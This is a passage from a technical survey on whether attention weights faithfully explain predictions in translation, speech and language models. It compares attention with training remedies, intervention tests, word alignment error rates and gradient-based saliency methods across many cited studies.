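F(M) = output words that change under the tests / all output words

The tests again made the weights uniform, shuffled them or removed the largest one, and a word counted only if it changed under all three. The score is therefore based on words that changed, whereas the earlier percentages were based on words that stayed the same. Moradi and colleagues had previously described attention as simply unreliable, but they now wrote that it is clearly useful in translation and must be largely faithful, so the sensible question is how faithful it is and whether training can improve it.

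To improve the score, they added a term to the training loss:

log p(ŷ | x, altered weights)

Here ŷ is the word the model predicts with its own attention weights. Minimizing this term trains the model to assign ŷ a low probability when the attention weights are wrong. Training with the term from the start worked poorly, so they first trained an ordinary translation model and then fine-tuned it with the term. They also stopped rewarding further decreases once the probability of ŷ was low enough, because the logarithm would otherwise fall without limit and outweigh the translation objective.

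| Model | Content words | Function words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-English, ordinary | 76% | 32% | 24.85 |
| German-English, fine-tuned | 89% | 86% | 25.21 |
| Czech-English, ordinary | 78% | 33% | 19.68 |
| Czech-English, fine-tuned | 89% | 82% | 20.40 |

The BLEU scores are averages over three separately trained models, and the ordinary models received extra training to keep the comparison fair. Fine-tuning may have improved translation by making the decoder rely less on guessing from the English it had already written. In one German example, something is hundreds of kilometers away *im norden* ("in the north"). The ordinary model wrote "away from north america", and changing its attention weights made no difference. The fine-tuned model wrote "away from north", which is clumsy but doesn't add "america".

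In the ordinary German-English model, 84% of numbers passed the tests, compared with 63% of nouns, 47% of verbs and 13% of particles. Numbers are hard to guess from context, so the decoder has to get them from the source. More than half of the verbs failed, even though verbs are content words.

Concentrating the attention weights on fewer words did not improve the scores. Moradi and colleagues trained another model with a penalty on the entropy of its weights, which halved the entropy but left the German-English scores at 76% for content words and 33% for function words. The fine-tuned model had slightly more diffuse weights than the ordinary one. A single bright square in a heatmap is not evidence that the decoder depended on that source word.

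The improvement in F(M) is harder to judge, because the researchers trained the model on the same three tests that define the score. A model could in principle get a perfect score by detecting unusual context vectors and outputting a different word, regardless of how it normally chooses words. There is some evidence against this, since Czech-English models fine-tuned only on shuffled weights also did much better on uniform weights, where the share of function words that changed rose from 48% to 97%. This shows that the decoder became more dependent on its context vector, but not that a high attention weight identifies the right source word, since fine-tuning did nothing to stop the encoder from mixing information from different words.

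### Interventions on Transformers

All these tests used recurrent models that are now obsolete. Moradi and colleagues expected larger models to be less faithful because a stronger decoder predicts the next word better, but they left Transformers to future work.

Cross-attention as a whole matters in Transformers. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) reports that translation broke down when researchers removed more than 60% of the cross-attention heads. The model still translated reasonably well, with BLEU around 30, when only 20% of the heads were left in either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention.

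Individual attention weights can be systematically misleading. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, studied a German-to-English Transformer that often put most of its weight on the end-of-sentence marker or the final period. In each of five training runs, one of these tokens became an attention sink with a value vector close to zero, so the decoder could attend to it when its prediction required little information from the source.

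To check when this happened, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added slight noise to the vectors of the source words, and separately to those of the English words already produced, and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. In their main example, *gentlemen* depended heavily on the preceding English, while the first piece of the name *Burtone* depended almost entirely on the German. The attention weights at *gentlemen* went mostly to the closing tokens. These weights are useless as a word alignment, but they correctly indicate that the model took little from the source at that step.

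For 49.1% of prepositions and similar words in the test set, more than half the attention weight was on the closing tokens, compared with 6.8% of numbers. This fits the earlier results on recurrent models. But the figure was only 9.4% for determiners such as *the* and 4.5% for auxiliary verbs, both lower than the 24% for nouns, so the pattern does not hold for all function words. The evidence linking these weights to the source's influence is also mainly one worked example and these counts. Ferrando and Costa-jussà did not test whether moving the weights back to ordinary words would change the output.

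Tokens that name a language attract weight in the same way as closing tokens. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) examines NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, in which every sentence also begins with a token naming its language. Because these tokens are present at every step, they dominate any heatmap that averages over heads and output words.

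### Interventions since 2025

Recent studies mostly intervene on whole heads or on the encoder's vectors to find which component causes a particular behavior. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) investigated why Whisper, a speech recognition model, sometimes repeats itself endlessly. Changing the output of cross-attention reduced the repetition substantially, while changes to the decoder's self-attention and feed-forward layers had no measurable effect. One cross-attention head was disproportionately important. This is good causal evidence about that head, but it doesn't show whether the head's weights point to the relevant part of the recording.

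Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, came closer to testing the weights themselves, in models that transcribe or translate speech. They set random selections of encoder vectors to zero 20,000 times and measured how much the predictions changed, which gave them an importance score for each vector and output token. The correlation between these scores and cross-attention, averaged over heads and layers, ranged from about 0.52 to 0.75 across models and languages. They describe this as capturing 52% to 75% of the relevance, but the share of variation that the two measures have in common is the square of the correlation, which is between 27% and 56%. Averaged weights are therefore a rough guide to which encoder vectors matter, even before accounting for mixing inside the encoder.

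*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes a more targeted intervention from 2025 for translation that uses surrounding sentences as context. Researchers shift a head's attention toward a specific linguistic relation, such as the link between a pronoun and the noun it refers to, and check whether the model gets better at choosing the correct translation over a wrong one. The 2026 paper proposes using gradients to predict the result with less computation. Unlike tests with uniform or shuffled weights, this kind of intervention can show that a particular head uses a particular link.

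Large language models usually translate without a separate encoder, so they have no cross-attention to test. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) instead replaced the outputs of selected heads with averages from other inputs. Disabling the heads it had identified as crucial sharply reduced English-to-Chinese accuracy, while disabling random heads changed accuracy by no more than 2%. *Translation Heads* (2026) uses a related method, activation patching, which alters one component's activity and measures how the output changes. These experiments locate the heads that translation depends on, but a head can be essential even if the word with its highest attention weight contributes nothing.

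## Training attention to align or to explain

Ordinary training adjusts attention weights only to improve the model's predictions, so the weights need not have any particular meaning. Between 2015 and 2020, several groups tried to give them one by changing the training loss or the network. Some wanted a large weight to show that two words translate each other, and others wanted it to show that a word mattered to the model's answer. The recurrent networks and small Transformers they used are now obsolete, but their results help explain why ordinary attention behaves as it does.

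### Supervised attention

In *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention* (2016), Liu, Utiyama and colleagues thought that attention aligned words poorly partly because the model computes its attention weights before it chooses the output word, whereas GIZA++ aligns words using both complete sentences. They ran GIZA++ on their Chinese-English training data and used the resulting alignments to train the attention of a model based on the 2014 design.

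They first turned the links into target weights, α̂_ij. If output word i has one link, the linked source word gets a target of 1 and all others get 0. If it has several links, they share the weight equally. A word with no link copies the target of the nearest linked word, preferably the one to its right. The loss for a sentence pair is then

−log p(y | x) + λD, where D = −Σ_i Σ_j α̂_ij log α_ij

The first term is the ordinary translation loss. The second grows when the model puts little weight on the linked words, and λ sets how much this second term counts. Liu and colleagues used λ = 0.3 in their main experiment.

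The earlier example of *the man has slept* shows what the extra term does. For French *a*, the model's weights were 0.02 on *the*, 0.08 on *man*, 0.40 on *has* and 0.50 on *slept*. If GIZA++ links *a* to *has*, this word contributes −log 0.40 = 0.92 to D, and so 0.27 to the loss. Raising the weight on *has* to 0.9 would cut the contribution to the loss to 0.03. The extra term adds the following to the gradient for each score:

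λ(α_ij − α̂_ij)

The gradient is −0.18 for *has*, 0.15 for *slept*, and close to zero for the other two words. Training moves each score against its gradient, so the score for *has* rises and the others fall.

Unlike the ordinary gradient, the new term does not shrink with the attention weight, so a linked word with little weight still gets a large correction. At the start of training, when every word of a 20-word sentence has a weight of 0.05, the term is −0.285 for the linked word. This may be why Liu and colleagues' supervised model translated much better than the ordinary one early in training.

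Supervision reduced the alignment error rate from 0.506 to 0.433, still higher than GIZA++'s 0.306. It also raised BLEU by 1.6 to 2.5 points on three news test sets. On a travel dataset with only 30,000 sentence pairs, BLEU rose from 35.9 to 40.7. *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation* (Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah, 2016) used much the same idea and reported better Chinese-to-English translation and alignment.

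These gains suggest that good translation doesn't require many of ordinary attention's departures from word alignment. They don't contradict Ghader and Monz's view that verbs need information from other words. If training pushes attention away from a verb's subject, the encoder can put more information about the subject into the verb's own annotation. The heatmap would then look more like a word alignment, but its word labels would describe the annotations less accurately. The extra term would not prevent this, since it depends only on the weights and not on the annotations' content.

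### Mixed effects on translation

Supervision helped less in another study from the same year. In *Guided Alignment Training for Topic-Aware Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Matusov and colleagues (2016) tested a similar loss on English-French e-commerce product titles and German-English talks. BLEU rose from 18.6 to between 20.2 and 20.9 for product titles, depending on the settings, but only from 23.4 to 23.8 for talks. The translation edit rate for talks (lower is better) worsened from 60.1 to 60.8. Both measures did improve for talks when the researchers added supervision to a model with two other changes.

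Ghader and Monz's contrast between nouns and verbs may explain the difference, since product titles contain many names that the model doesn't know.

Some of the BLEU gain may simply come from better copying rather than better translation by the network. Chen, Matusov and colleagues replaced numbers and product specifications with placeholders, then used the attention weights to decide which original content to restore in the translation. They copied unknown words in the same way. More accurate weights could therefore raise BLEU even if the decoder produced the same sequence of words and placeholders. This would help product titles most.

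In *Alignment-Based Neural Machine Translation*, Alkhouli, Bretschner and colleagues (2016) replaced attention with two networks. One predicts how far to jump in the source sentence from the previous alignment link to the next. The other predicts the output word from the last few output words and a small window of source words around the new link. The decoder searches for a good combination of links and words.

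In this system, a link limits which source words the second network can use directly. This restores part of the guarantee that phrase-based translation offered, though other source words can still influence the choice through the earlier output words. Alkhouli and colleagues reported better translations than those of an attention-based model on two tasks, so at the time a more transparent design did not necessarily mean worse translations.

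### Agreement between translation directions

Attention can also improve without links from another program. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Agreement-based Joint Training for Bidirectional Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, trained a Chinese-to-English and an English-to-Chinese model together and penalized them when their attention weights disagreed. Let α_ij be the first model's weight on source word j when it produces word i of the translation, and β_ji the second model's weight on word i when it produces word j. The penalty is proportional to

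−log Σ_i Σ_j α_ij β_ji

If both models give a pair of words a weight of 0.9, the product is 0.81. If both give it 0.2, the product is only 0.04, although the models agree equally well. Cheng and colleagues also tried a penalty on the squared difference between the weights, which is zero in both cases. The product worked better, with a BLEU score of 32.65 against 31.65 on their validation data, probably because it favors confident agreement.

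The table compares joint training with supervised attention. Both studies measured AER on hand-aligned Chinese-English sentences from the same collection.

| Training method | AER with ordinary training | AER with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Links from GIZA++, Chinese to English (Liu and colleagues) | 0.506 | 0.433 |
| Agreement, Chinese to English (Cheng and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.475 |
| Agreement, English to Chinese (Cheng and colleagues) | 0.525 | 0.467 |

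Agreement reduced errors by about as much as supervision did, so ordinary attention must already contain a lot of alignment information that a single model uses inconsistently. BLEU rose by 0.5 to 2.0 points on five Chinese-to-English test sets and by 0.1 to 1.1 points for English-to-Chinese. As in the study of product titles, some of this gain may come from copying, because Cheng and colleagues used the weights to replace unknown words.

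The penalty should also discourage the one-position shift. Suppose the two sentences have the same word order and both models attend one position too early. When the first model produces word 5 of the translation, it attends to source word 4. When the second model produces source word 4, it attends to word 3 of the translation, not word 5. The large weights never coincide, so the penalty is high. Cheng and colleagues did not check for shifts, but removing them could explain some of the improvement.

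### A separate layer for alignment

Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, left the translation model unchanged and added an attention layer on top of it. They trained only this layer to predict the next word of the translation, again without alignment links.

An ordinary Transformer decoder layer adds its input to the result of attention, so information in the decoder can reach the output without passing through the weighted sum. The alignment layer omits this addition and predicts the word from a weighted sum of source vectors alone, so the decoder can influence the prediction only through the weights. Each source vector is the average of a word's original vector and its encoder output, which produced better alignments than either vector alone.

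Zenkel and colleagues then improved the attention weights for sentences whose translation was already known. They started with the layer's own weights and took three gradient steps to make the known word more probable. The table gives the alignment error rate (AER) for German-English.

| Method | German to English | Both directions merged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all cross-attention weights | 0.665 | 0.509 |
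| Alignment layer | 0.315 | 0.271 |
| Alignment layer, weights adjusted to the known word | 0.266 | 0.212 |
| GIZA++ | 0.210 | 0.214 |

The average in the first row is a weak baseline for ordinary attention because much of the Transformer's attention went to the final punctuation mark. The shifted reading of Chen, Liu and colleagues later brought the AER of ordinary attention down to 0.179, so the extra layer was a convenient way to extract alignments but not the only one.

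The starting weights mattered a lot. When Zenkel and colleagues started the adjustment from random weights instead, the merged AER was 0.613, and different random starts led to different alignments. Making a known word more probable is evidently not enough to identify its corresponding source word.

A year later, the same researchers built a better aligner, described in *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++* (Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero, 2020). They added a loss that favors links between neighboring words. For each output word, the loss is the negative logarithm of half the total weight in the heaviest two-by-two block of the heatmap. Two weights of 1 next to each other on a diagonal give −log 1 = 0. If they are far apart, no block contains more than one of them, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. A neat diagonal in these heatmaps is therefore partly a result of the loss.

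They also adjusted the weights to suit the translation models for both directions at once and trained a final layer on the resulting alignments. For German-English, the merged alignments had an alignment error rate (AER) of 0.163, compared with 0.187 for GIZA++. The system also beat GIZA++ on English-French and Romanian-English.

Neither system affected translation quality, because the alignment layer plays no part in producing the translation. For the same reason, its weights don't explain why the translation model chose a word. The final layer of the 2020 system even uses the complete translation, including words that come after the one it is aligning. It is still a good tool for tasks such as transferring underlining from a source text to its translation.

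### Making annotations less alike

In the other group of studies, which mostly used classifiers, the goal was for the weights to explain the answer. One option is to train attention on words that people have marked as evidence. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) reports that this also brought the weights closer to the words the model relied on, even with only a few marked examples. Without such training, attention sometimes picked the marked words less often than chance. But this result comes from a single dataset, and the paper warns that plausibility and faithfulness need not occur together.

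Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, changed the annotations instead. They suspected that attention weights in recurrent classifiers meant little because the annotations were too similar. To measure this, they averaged the annotations of a text and computed

conicity = average of cos(h_j, h̄) over all positions j

where h̄ is the average annotation. The annotations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have a conicity of 0.80. Ordinary recurrent encoders had conicities between 0.43 and 0.77, while vectors with random directions had values between 0.02 and 0.30.

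They tried two remedies. The first adds conicity to the training loss to favor more varied annotations. The second changes the encoder to subtract from each new annotation the part that points in the average direction of the earlier ones. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes a model that processes each word without its context.

| Task | Ordinary encoder | Conicity penalty | Subtraction | No context |
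|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film texts (SST) | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 88.29 |
| Amazon reviews | 93.73 | 92.90 | 93.04 | 87.88 |
| Diabetes | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 63.07 | 58.19 | 54.30 | 37.40 |

The penalty usually lowered accuracy by a point or two, but by nearly five on the CNN questions. On the two film datasets, the modified models were at best slightly better than the one without context. For those tasks, removing the recurrent encoder would be simpler and ensure that each annotation described only its own word. The remedies are more useful where context matters, as with the Amazon reviews.

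With the penalty, researchers usually had to remove fewer of the most heavily weighted annotations to change a model's answer, and shuffling the weights changed the output much more than in the ordinary models. The shuffling result follows almost directly from the design, since averages of very different vectors depend more on the weights. The shift of attention to more relevant words is a better sign. On Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11% of the text but received 28.6% of the attention in the ordinary model. The penalty reduced this to 3.1%, and adjectives received more attention. Low conicity doesn't guarantee that attention will shift to relevant words, because two annotations can be very different and still describe each other's words.

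Mohankumar and colleagues also asked 15 computer science graduates which of two heatmaps better explained a prediction. The graduates preferred the one from the penalized model for 72.3% of Yelp reviews and 62.2% of examples from the inference task. These preferences are evidence that people find the heatmaps plausible, but not that the heatmaps faithfully reflect how the model made its predictions.

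### Tying annotations to their own words

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, dealt with the word labels more directly. A classifier only has to get the answer right, so its encoder has no reason to preserve information about each word. They tried several ways to make it do so:

- Attach each word's original vector to its annotation, or add the two together.
- Penalize the squared distance between the annotation and the word's vector, which they call tying.
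- Hide 15% of the words and train the encoder to predict them as well.

The table gives F1 in percent for models with additive scoring. The number in parentheses is how many points the model lost when the researchers shuffled its attention weights.

| Task | Ordinary | Word vector attached | Tying | Predicting hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (5.0) | 83.7 (4.7) | 83.5 (18.0) | 82.8 (15.6) |
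| AG News | 95.9 (3.9) | 95.9 (2.6) | 95.0 (14.6) | 95.2 (6.6) |
| IMDB | 88.3 (13.4) | 88.3 (14.0) | 87.1 (43.3) | 87.5 (26.5) |
| Anemia | 92.4 (22.4) | 92.8 (22.2) | 91.3 (27.6) | 89.7 (37.7) |

Tying made the models depend much more on their attention weights and lowered scores by no more than 1.2 points on these tasks. Attaching the word's vector to the annotation had almost no effect here, presumably because the final layer could ignore the vector and use the annotation as before.

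Tutek and Šnajder also showed why shuffling does so little in an ordinary classifier. The weights sum to 1, so the final layer's score splits exactly into one score per annotation:

W c + b = α_1 (W h_1 + b) + … + α_T (W h_T + b)

If every annotation alone would give a score between 1.9 and 2.1, no choice of attention weights can produce a score outside that range. The model came close to this on AG News, where a single annotation gave the model's answer an average probability of 0.887, with 0.5 being neutral. Even the annotation of an unimportant word contained the answer. Tying reduced the average to 0.615, so fewer annotations could support the answer on their own.

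This supports the suspicion that the recurrent encoder caused many of the results in Jain and Wallace's and Serrano and Smith's experiments. That explanation may apply less to translation, because a translation model needs most of the source words, so its encoder cannot discard them as freely.

Tutek and Šnajder argue that sensitivity to shuffling the weights supports interpretability, since fewer sets of weights then fit the model's answer. But sensitivity alone does not show that the highest weight marks the most important word. They also repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment with trained adversaries and found the results hard to interpret, because they could not tell a misleading set of weights from a valid alternative explanation.

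The remedy also tended to be less effective in deeper networks. On IMDB, shuffling lowered the tied model's score by 43.3 points with one recurrent layer but by 21.3 with three. Some other three-layer models showed the opposite pattern, and Tutek and Šnajder call these results far from conclusive. They recommend their methods to anyone who wants to interpret attention, but warn that the methods are not foolproof and that one bad explanation could have serious consequences. Training can also make attention a misleading guide to which inputs a model uses.

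### Selecting one annotation

Another approach is to have the model use fewer annotations. In *hard attention*, the model samples one position according to its attention weights and passes on only the annotation at that position. The sampled position therefore identifies exactly which annotation entered the context vector.

Deng and colleagues explain why such models are difficult to train. If g(h_j) is the probability of the correct word given annotation j, a true hidden-alignment model maximizes the logarithm of the average probability, whereas hard attention maximizes the average logarithm:

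Σ_j α_j log g(h_j) ≤ log Σ_j α_j g(h_j)

In the earlier toy example, the right-hand side is −0.41 and the left-hand side is −2.06. Position 2 has only a quarter of the weight, but the word has almost no probability there, so its logarithm dominates the average. Hard attention also has to estimate its gradients from random draws, which makes training noisier.

Their alternative, *variational attention*, draws positions during training from the second network described earlier, which has access to the correct translation. If q_j is the probability that this network gives to position j, the model maximizes

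Σ_j q_j log g(h_j) − KL(q ‖ α)

The second term keeps the two sets of probabilities close. If q equals the alignment probabilities given the known word (0.88, 0.00 and 0.12 in the example), the whole expression equals exactly −0.41 and the gap disappears.

Deng and colleagues found that averaging the predictions exactly improved results on translation and on answering questions about pictures. Hard-attention training lost these gains, while variational attention kept most of them and trained about as fast as ordinary attention. Treating alignment as a hidden variable therefore did not have to reduce accuracy, although the usual way of training hard attention did.

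Sparse attention is a compromise that replaces softmax with a function that can give some positions a weight of exactly zero, so their annotations contribute nothing to the context vector. Mohankumar and colleagues reviewed this work in 2020 and noted that nobody had studied in detail whether sparse weights gave faithful or plausible explanations. In a later experiment, Moradi and colleagues halved the entropy of a translation model's attention weights without making them more faithful, which gives some reason to doubt that sparsity helps. With both hard and sparse attention, the encoder can also mix information from different words, so a source word with a weight of zero can still influence the output.

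## Attention compared with measures of input influence

The training methods above try to make attention a better explanation, but Bastings and Filippova questioned the need for this. A developer who wants to know which input words mattered most to a prediction can use a saliency method, which measures this directly and takes into account the whole path from input to output. They saw no way to argue for attention for that user and goal. They also found it ironic that researchers judged attention by its correlation with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients as the test could use them as the explanation.

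The argument is good if saliency methods work, but they differ a lot from one another, and some do worse than attention in the comparisons below.

### Sensitivity and saliency

Let x_j be the vector for input word j and p the probability of the output. Bastings and Filippova distinguish two quantities that people often confuse:

sensitivity of word j = ‖∂p/∂x_j‖

saliency of word j = (∂p/∂x_j) · x_j

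Sensitivity is the length of the gradient. It measures how fast the output can change if the word's vector moves in the most effective direction, regardless of how far the vector already extends in that direction. Saliency, in the version called gradient × input, measures how fast the output changes as the word's vector grows or shrinks. Suppose word A has the vector (2, 0) and the gradient (0.1, 0.5), while word B has the vector (1, 1) and the gradient (0.2, 0.2). Word A has the higher sensitivity (0.51 compared with 0.28), but word B has the higher saliency (0.4 compared with 0.2).

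The gradient and gradient × input can both fail when part of the network is saturated, meaning that its output has leveled off. For example, tanh(3x) is 0.995 when the input x is 1, and 0 without the input (x = 0). The gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.03, so gradient × input attributes just 0.03 of the 0.995 to the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from a baseline, here x = 0, to the actual input. It attributes the full 0.995 to the input, but the result depends on the choice of baseline, and words have no obvious equivalent of zero.

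### The reply that attention is cheap

Attention weights are computed as part of the prediction, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. Bastings and Filippova argued that gradients take only one line of code and one backward pass through the network, which is still very fast.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared explanation methods on film reviews using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open language model from 2024. Extracting attention took 0.31 seconds per review, and gradient × input took 0.63. That difference is too small to justify accepting a worse explanation. But integrated gradients took 6.45 seconds, and value zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero at a time and measures the effect, took 45.2. Computation time is a reasonable objection to these slower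 methods, especially for explaining thousands of outputs.

Bastings and Filippova did not object to using attention for other purposes. They considered its role inside a model a good research topic. They also cited an experiment, involving a different user and goal, in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster than ordinary or random attention did.

### Word saliency in translation

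Ding and colleagues tested saliency on the task for which attention was invented. Their word saliency for source word j and output word i is

ψ_ij = (∂p(y_i)/∂x_j) · x_j

which is gradient × input applied to one word of the translation. They derived it by treating each source word as a switch that selects a vector from the vocabulary table, and asking how the probability of y_i would respond if that switch moved slightly.

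They expected the plain version to make mistakes, because a gradient describes only the immediate neighborhood of the input and can vanish where the network is saturated. They therefore used SmoothGrad, a technique from computer vision, to average the saliency over 30 copies of the sentence, each with random noise added to its word vectors. The table gives alignment error rates for German to English, with the decoder forced to produce the human translation.

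| Measure | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.428 | 0.385 | 0.534 |
| Attention, averaged over noisy copies | 0.473 | 0.402 | 0.558 |
| Word saliency, no noise | 0.475 | 0.331 | 0.777 |
| Word saliency, averaged over noisy copies | 0.314 | 0.273 | 0.364 |

How well the gradient method worked depended on averaging and on the amount of noise. For the recurrent model, the plain gradient version was worse than attention, but the averaged version was the best of the four. In the Transformer, the plain version was close to useless. Noise by itself did not help, since it made attention worse in all three models. Ding and colleagues chose the amount of noise using 30 of the test sentences, and in their example, doubling it made the Transformer's alignment almost random.

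These models are obsolete, and the Transformer comparison was also unfair to attention because Ding and colleagues averaged the last layer's weights over all heads. On the same 508 test sentences, Chen, Liu and colleagues later got 0.333 from a better layer of their own Transformer, and 0.209 when they assigned the weights to the word the decoder had just received. By this measure, well-chosen attention weights do better than word saliency. But the weights behind the 0.209 result can't explain the model's choice of word, because they are computed after that choice.

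The larger problem is that a method can agree with human links without being faithful to the model. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, the German word *nur* ("only") had no counterpart in the English translation. An older formula, which averages the absolute values of the gradient, gave *nur* a high score for the English word *should*. Word saliency gave it a large negative score, meaning that *nur* made *should* less likely. The negative score is clearly better for alignment, since nobody would link the two words. But a developer seeking an explanation would want to know that a source word had made the model's choice much less likely, and a method that discarded negative influences would produce the same alignments without showing this.

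Ding and colleagues advised against using word alignment as a benchmark for saliency because alignments are ambiguous. They suggested simpler tasks with a clear answer, such as making a verb agree with its subject. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the model should choose the plural *are* because of *keys*. Even in this task, a model could produce the right verb for the wrong reason, and a faithful method would then attribute the verb to something other than *keys*.

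### Bad alignments that carry information

Ferrando and Costa-jussà argued the opposite, that attention can fail at alignment and still reflect how the model works. In their German-to-English Transformer, words whose attention weight went mainly to the end-of-sentence marker or the final period accounted for 60.6% of the alignment errors in the best layer. As described earlier, one of these closing tokens has a value vector close to zero, and the model tends to attend to them when its predictions depend little on the source.

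Their noise test, also described earlier, measures that need. The noise had a standard deviation of 1% of each vector's length. If p_1 to p_N are the probabilities of the next word for N noisy copies of the source, the contribution of the source is their variance:

C_source = [(p_1 − p̄)² + … + (p_N − p̄)²] / N

where p̄ is their average. The contribution of the preceding English words comes from adding noise to those words instead. Comparing the two contributions for the same output word is reasonable. Comparing one word's source contribution with another's is riskier, because a probability that is already close to 0 or 1 has little room to vary.

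Gradients with respect to the English words then showed which of them mattered. *Ladies* had a large influence on *gentlemen*, *begin* on *by*, and *thanking* on *for*. Neither a word alignment nor a saliency map that covers only the source sentence can represent these links between English words.

The Transformer's architecture explains how attention weights that are useless as an alignment can still regulate how much source information the decoder receives. Each decoder layer adds the output of cross-attention to the decoder's existing vector, so when that output is close to zero, the vector barely changes. In the main example, the cross-attention output had a small norm for *and* and *gentlemen*. But lower layers have already added source information to the decoder's vector by then. A large weight on a closing token in layer 5 therefore means only that layer 5 contributed little from the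 source, and the word may still depend on the source through lower layers.

When Ferrando and Costa-jussà ignored the closing tokens and linked each word to the source token with the largest remaining weight, the alignment error rate fell from 0.477 to 0.393. The remaining weights therefore still contained some information about which source tokens the model was using. In a model like this one, a row of the heatmap can reasonably be read in two parts. The weight on the closing tokens indicates how little information the layer took from the source, and the other weights indicate which tokens that information came from. This reading works only if the closing token's value vector is close to zero, which needs to be checked first.

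The paper's title makes the stronger claim that the weights "largely explain" the model's predictions. There is good evidence for the regulating role, but much weaker evidence that the weights identify the influential source words.

### Separating context mixing from other errors

A poor match between attention and saliency can have two causes. The encoder may have moved information between positions, so that the weights correctly reflect the influence of the annotations, but the annotations are labeled with the wrong input positions. Or the weights may not reflect the influence of the annotations themselves. Papi and colleagues tried to separate these causes in speech models with 125 to 878 million parameters. The models transcribe English or Italian, and the two larger sizes also translate between them.

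They compared cross-attention with two saliency maps. The first covers the audio's spectrogram, which shows the energy of a sound by time and frequency. It comes from SPES, which groups the spectrogram into patches, blanks out a random selection of them 20,000 times, and measures how much the probabilities for each output token shift. The second, described earlier, covers the encoder's output vectors, which are the vectors that cross-attention weighs. Context mixing can lower the correlation with the audio map but not with the encoder map. The table gives correlations for attention averaged over all heads and layers.

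| Model and task | With audio saliency | With encoder-output saliency |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, English transcription | 0.577 | 0.752 |
| 474 million, English transcription | 0.633 | 0.706 |
| 474 million, English to Italian | 0.549 | 0.659 |
| 474 million, Italian transcription | 0.539 | 0.594 |
| 474 million, Italian to English | 0.485 | 0.519 |

Papi and colleagues conclude that attention captures about 50% of the relevance of the audio and, at best, 52% to 75% of the relevance of the encoder output. The audio percentage is again a correlation, and the correlations in the table correspond to only about 24% to 40% shared variation.

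The correlation is always higher for the encoder output, as expected from context mixing. Switching to the encoder output closes about two-fifths of the gap to a perfect correlation in the smallest model, but only about a fifteenth for Italian to English. Most of the mismatch therefore remains even where mixing can't be the cause.

The size of the mixing effect is uncertain. To compare the audio map with attention, Papi and colleagues had to compress many cells of the spectrogram into one number per time step. In a test on separate data, taking the largest value in each block gave a correlation of 0.572, and taking the average gave 0.459. This difference of 0.113 is larger than the difference between the two columns in most rows of the table. They chose the largest value because it also identified important audio better. Still, some of the apparent context mixing may be detail lost in compression.

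Averaging attention over heads gave a higher correlation with the audio map than using single heads. In the smallest model, the average of the last layer's heads reached 0.588, while individual heads ranged from −0.021 to 0.521, so a heatmap from one arbitrarily chosen head is likely to mislead.

They also tested the maps directly by blanking out the audio in order of importance and measuring how quickly the transcription deteriorated. On a scale where higher is better, attention scored 41.2, the compressed saliency map 52.9, and the full saliency map 91.3. The full map lets the test remove single frequencies at a given moment, which attention can't distinguish, so the fair comparison is between attention and the compressed map. Even that comparison somewhat favors saliency, because SPES, like the test, blanks out regions to find which ones are important.

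The argument that attention weights are quick to compute is stronger here. For the smallest model, producing the transcriptions with their attention weights took about 2.5 minutes, while the saliency maps took about 27 hours, roughly 650 times as long. For the largest model, the maps took six to eight days.

### Learning which heads to trust

If heads differ so much, a plain average wastes information. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learned how much to rely on each one. Their method, AT2, scores a piece s of the input as

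score(s) = Σ_l Σ_h θ_lh A_lh(s)

where A_lh(s) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to the piece, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θ_lh is a learned coefficient for that head.

Suppose piece A gets an attention weight of 0.6 from one head and 0.1 from another, while piece B gets 0.2 and 0.7. A plain average ranks B first, with 0.45 against 0.35. If the two heads' weights are instead multiplied by coefficients of 1 and 0.1 and then summed, A ranks first, with 0.61 against 0.27.

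To set the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues intervened on the inputs of 2,000 training examples. For each example, they made 32 copies of the input, each with about half its tokens removed at random, and recorded the probability the model gave the original response. They then chose the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining tokens would predict that probability. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but they are needed only once. Scoring a new response afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run.

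AT2 was tested on three open language models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were to find which parts of a supplied text a response depended on, and which parts of a model's written reasoning its final answer depended on. One test removed the five highest-scoring pieces and measured the drop in the response's probability. Another checked whether the scores predicted the effect of random removals. AT2 consistently beat both averaged attention and gradients. It did about as well as fitting a separate model to many removals for each response, even for a language model on which averaged attention did poorly.

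In one example, a model given a football report generated a sentence stating the lengths of a kicker's three field goals. Averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 gave high scores to tokens related to the field goals. Using AT2's scores to cut irrelevant passages from the input also improved the models' answers to questions that require combining facts from two passages.

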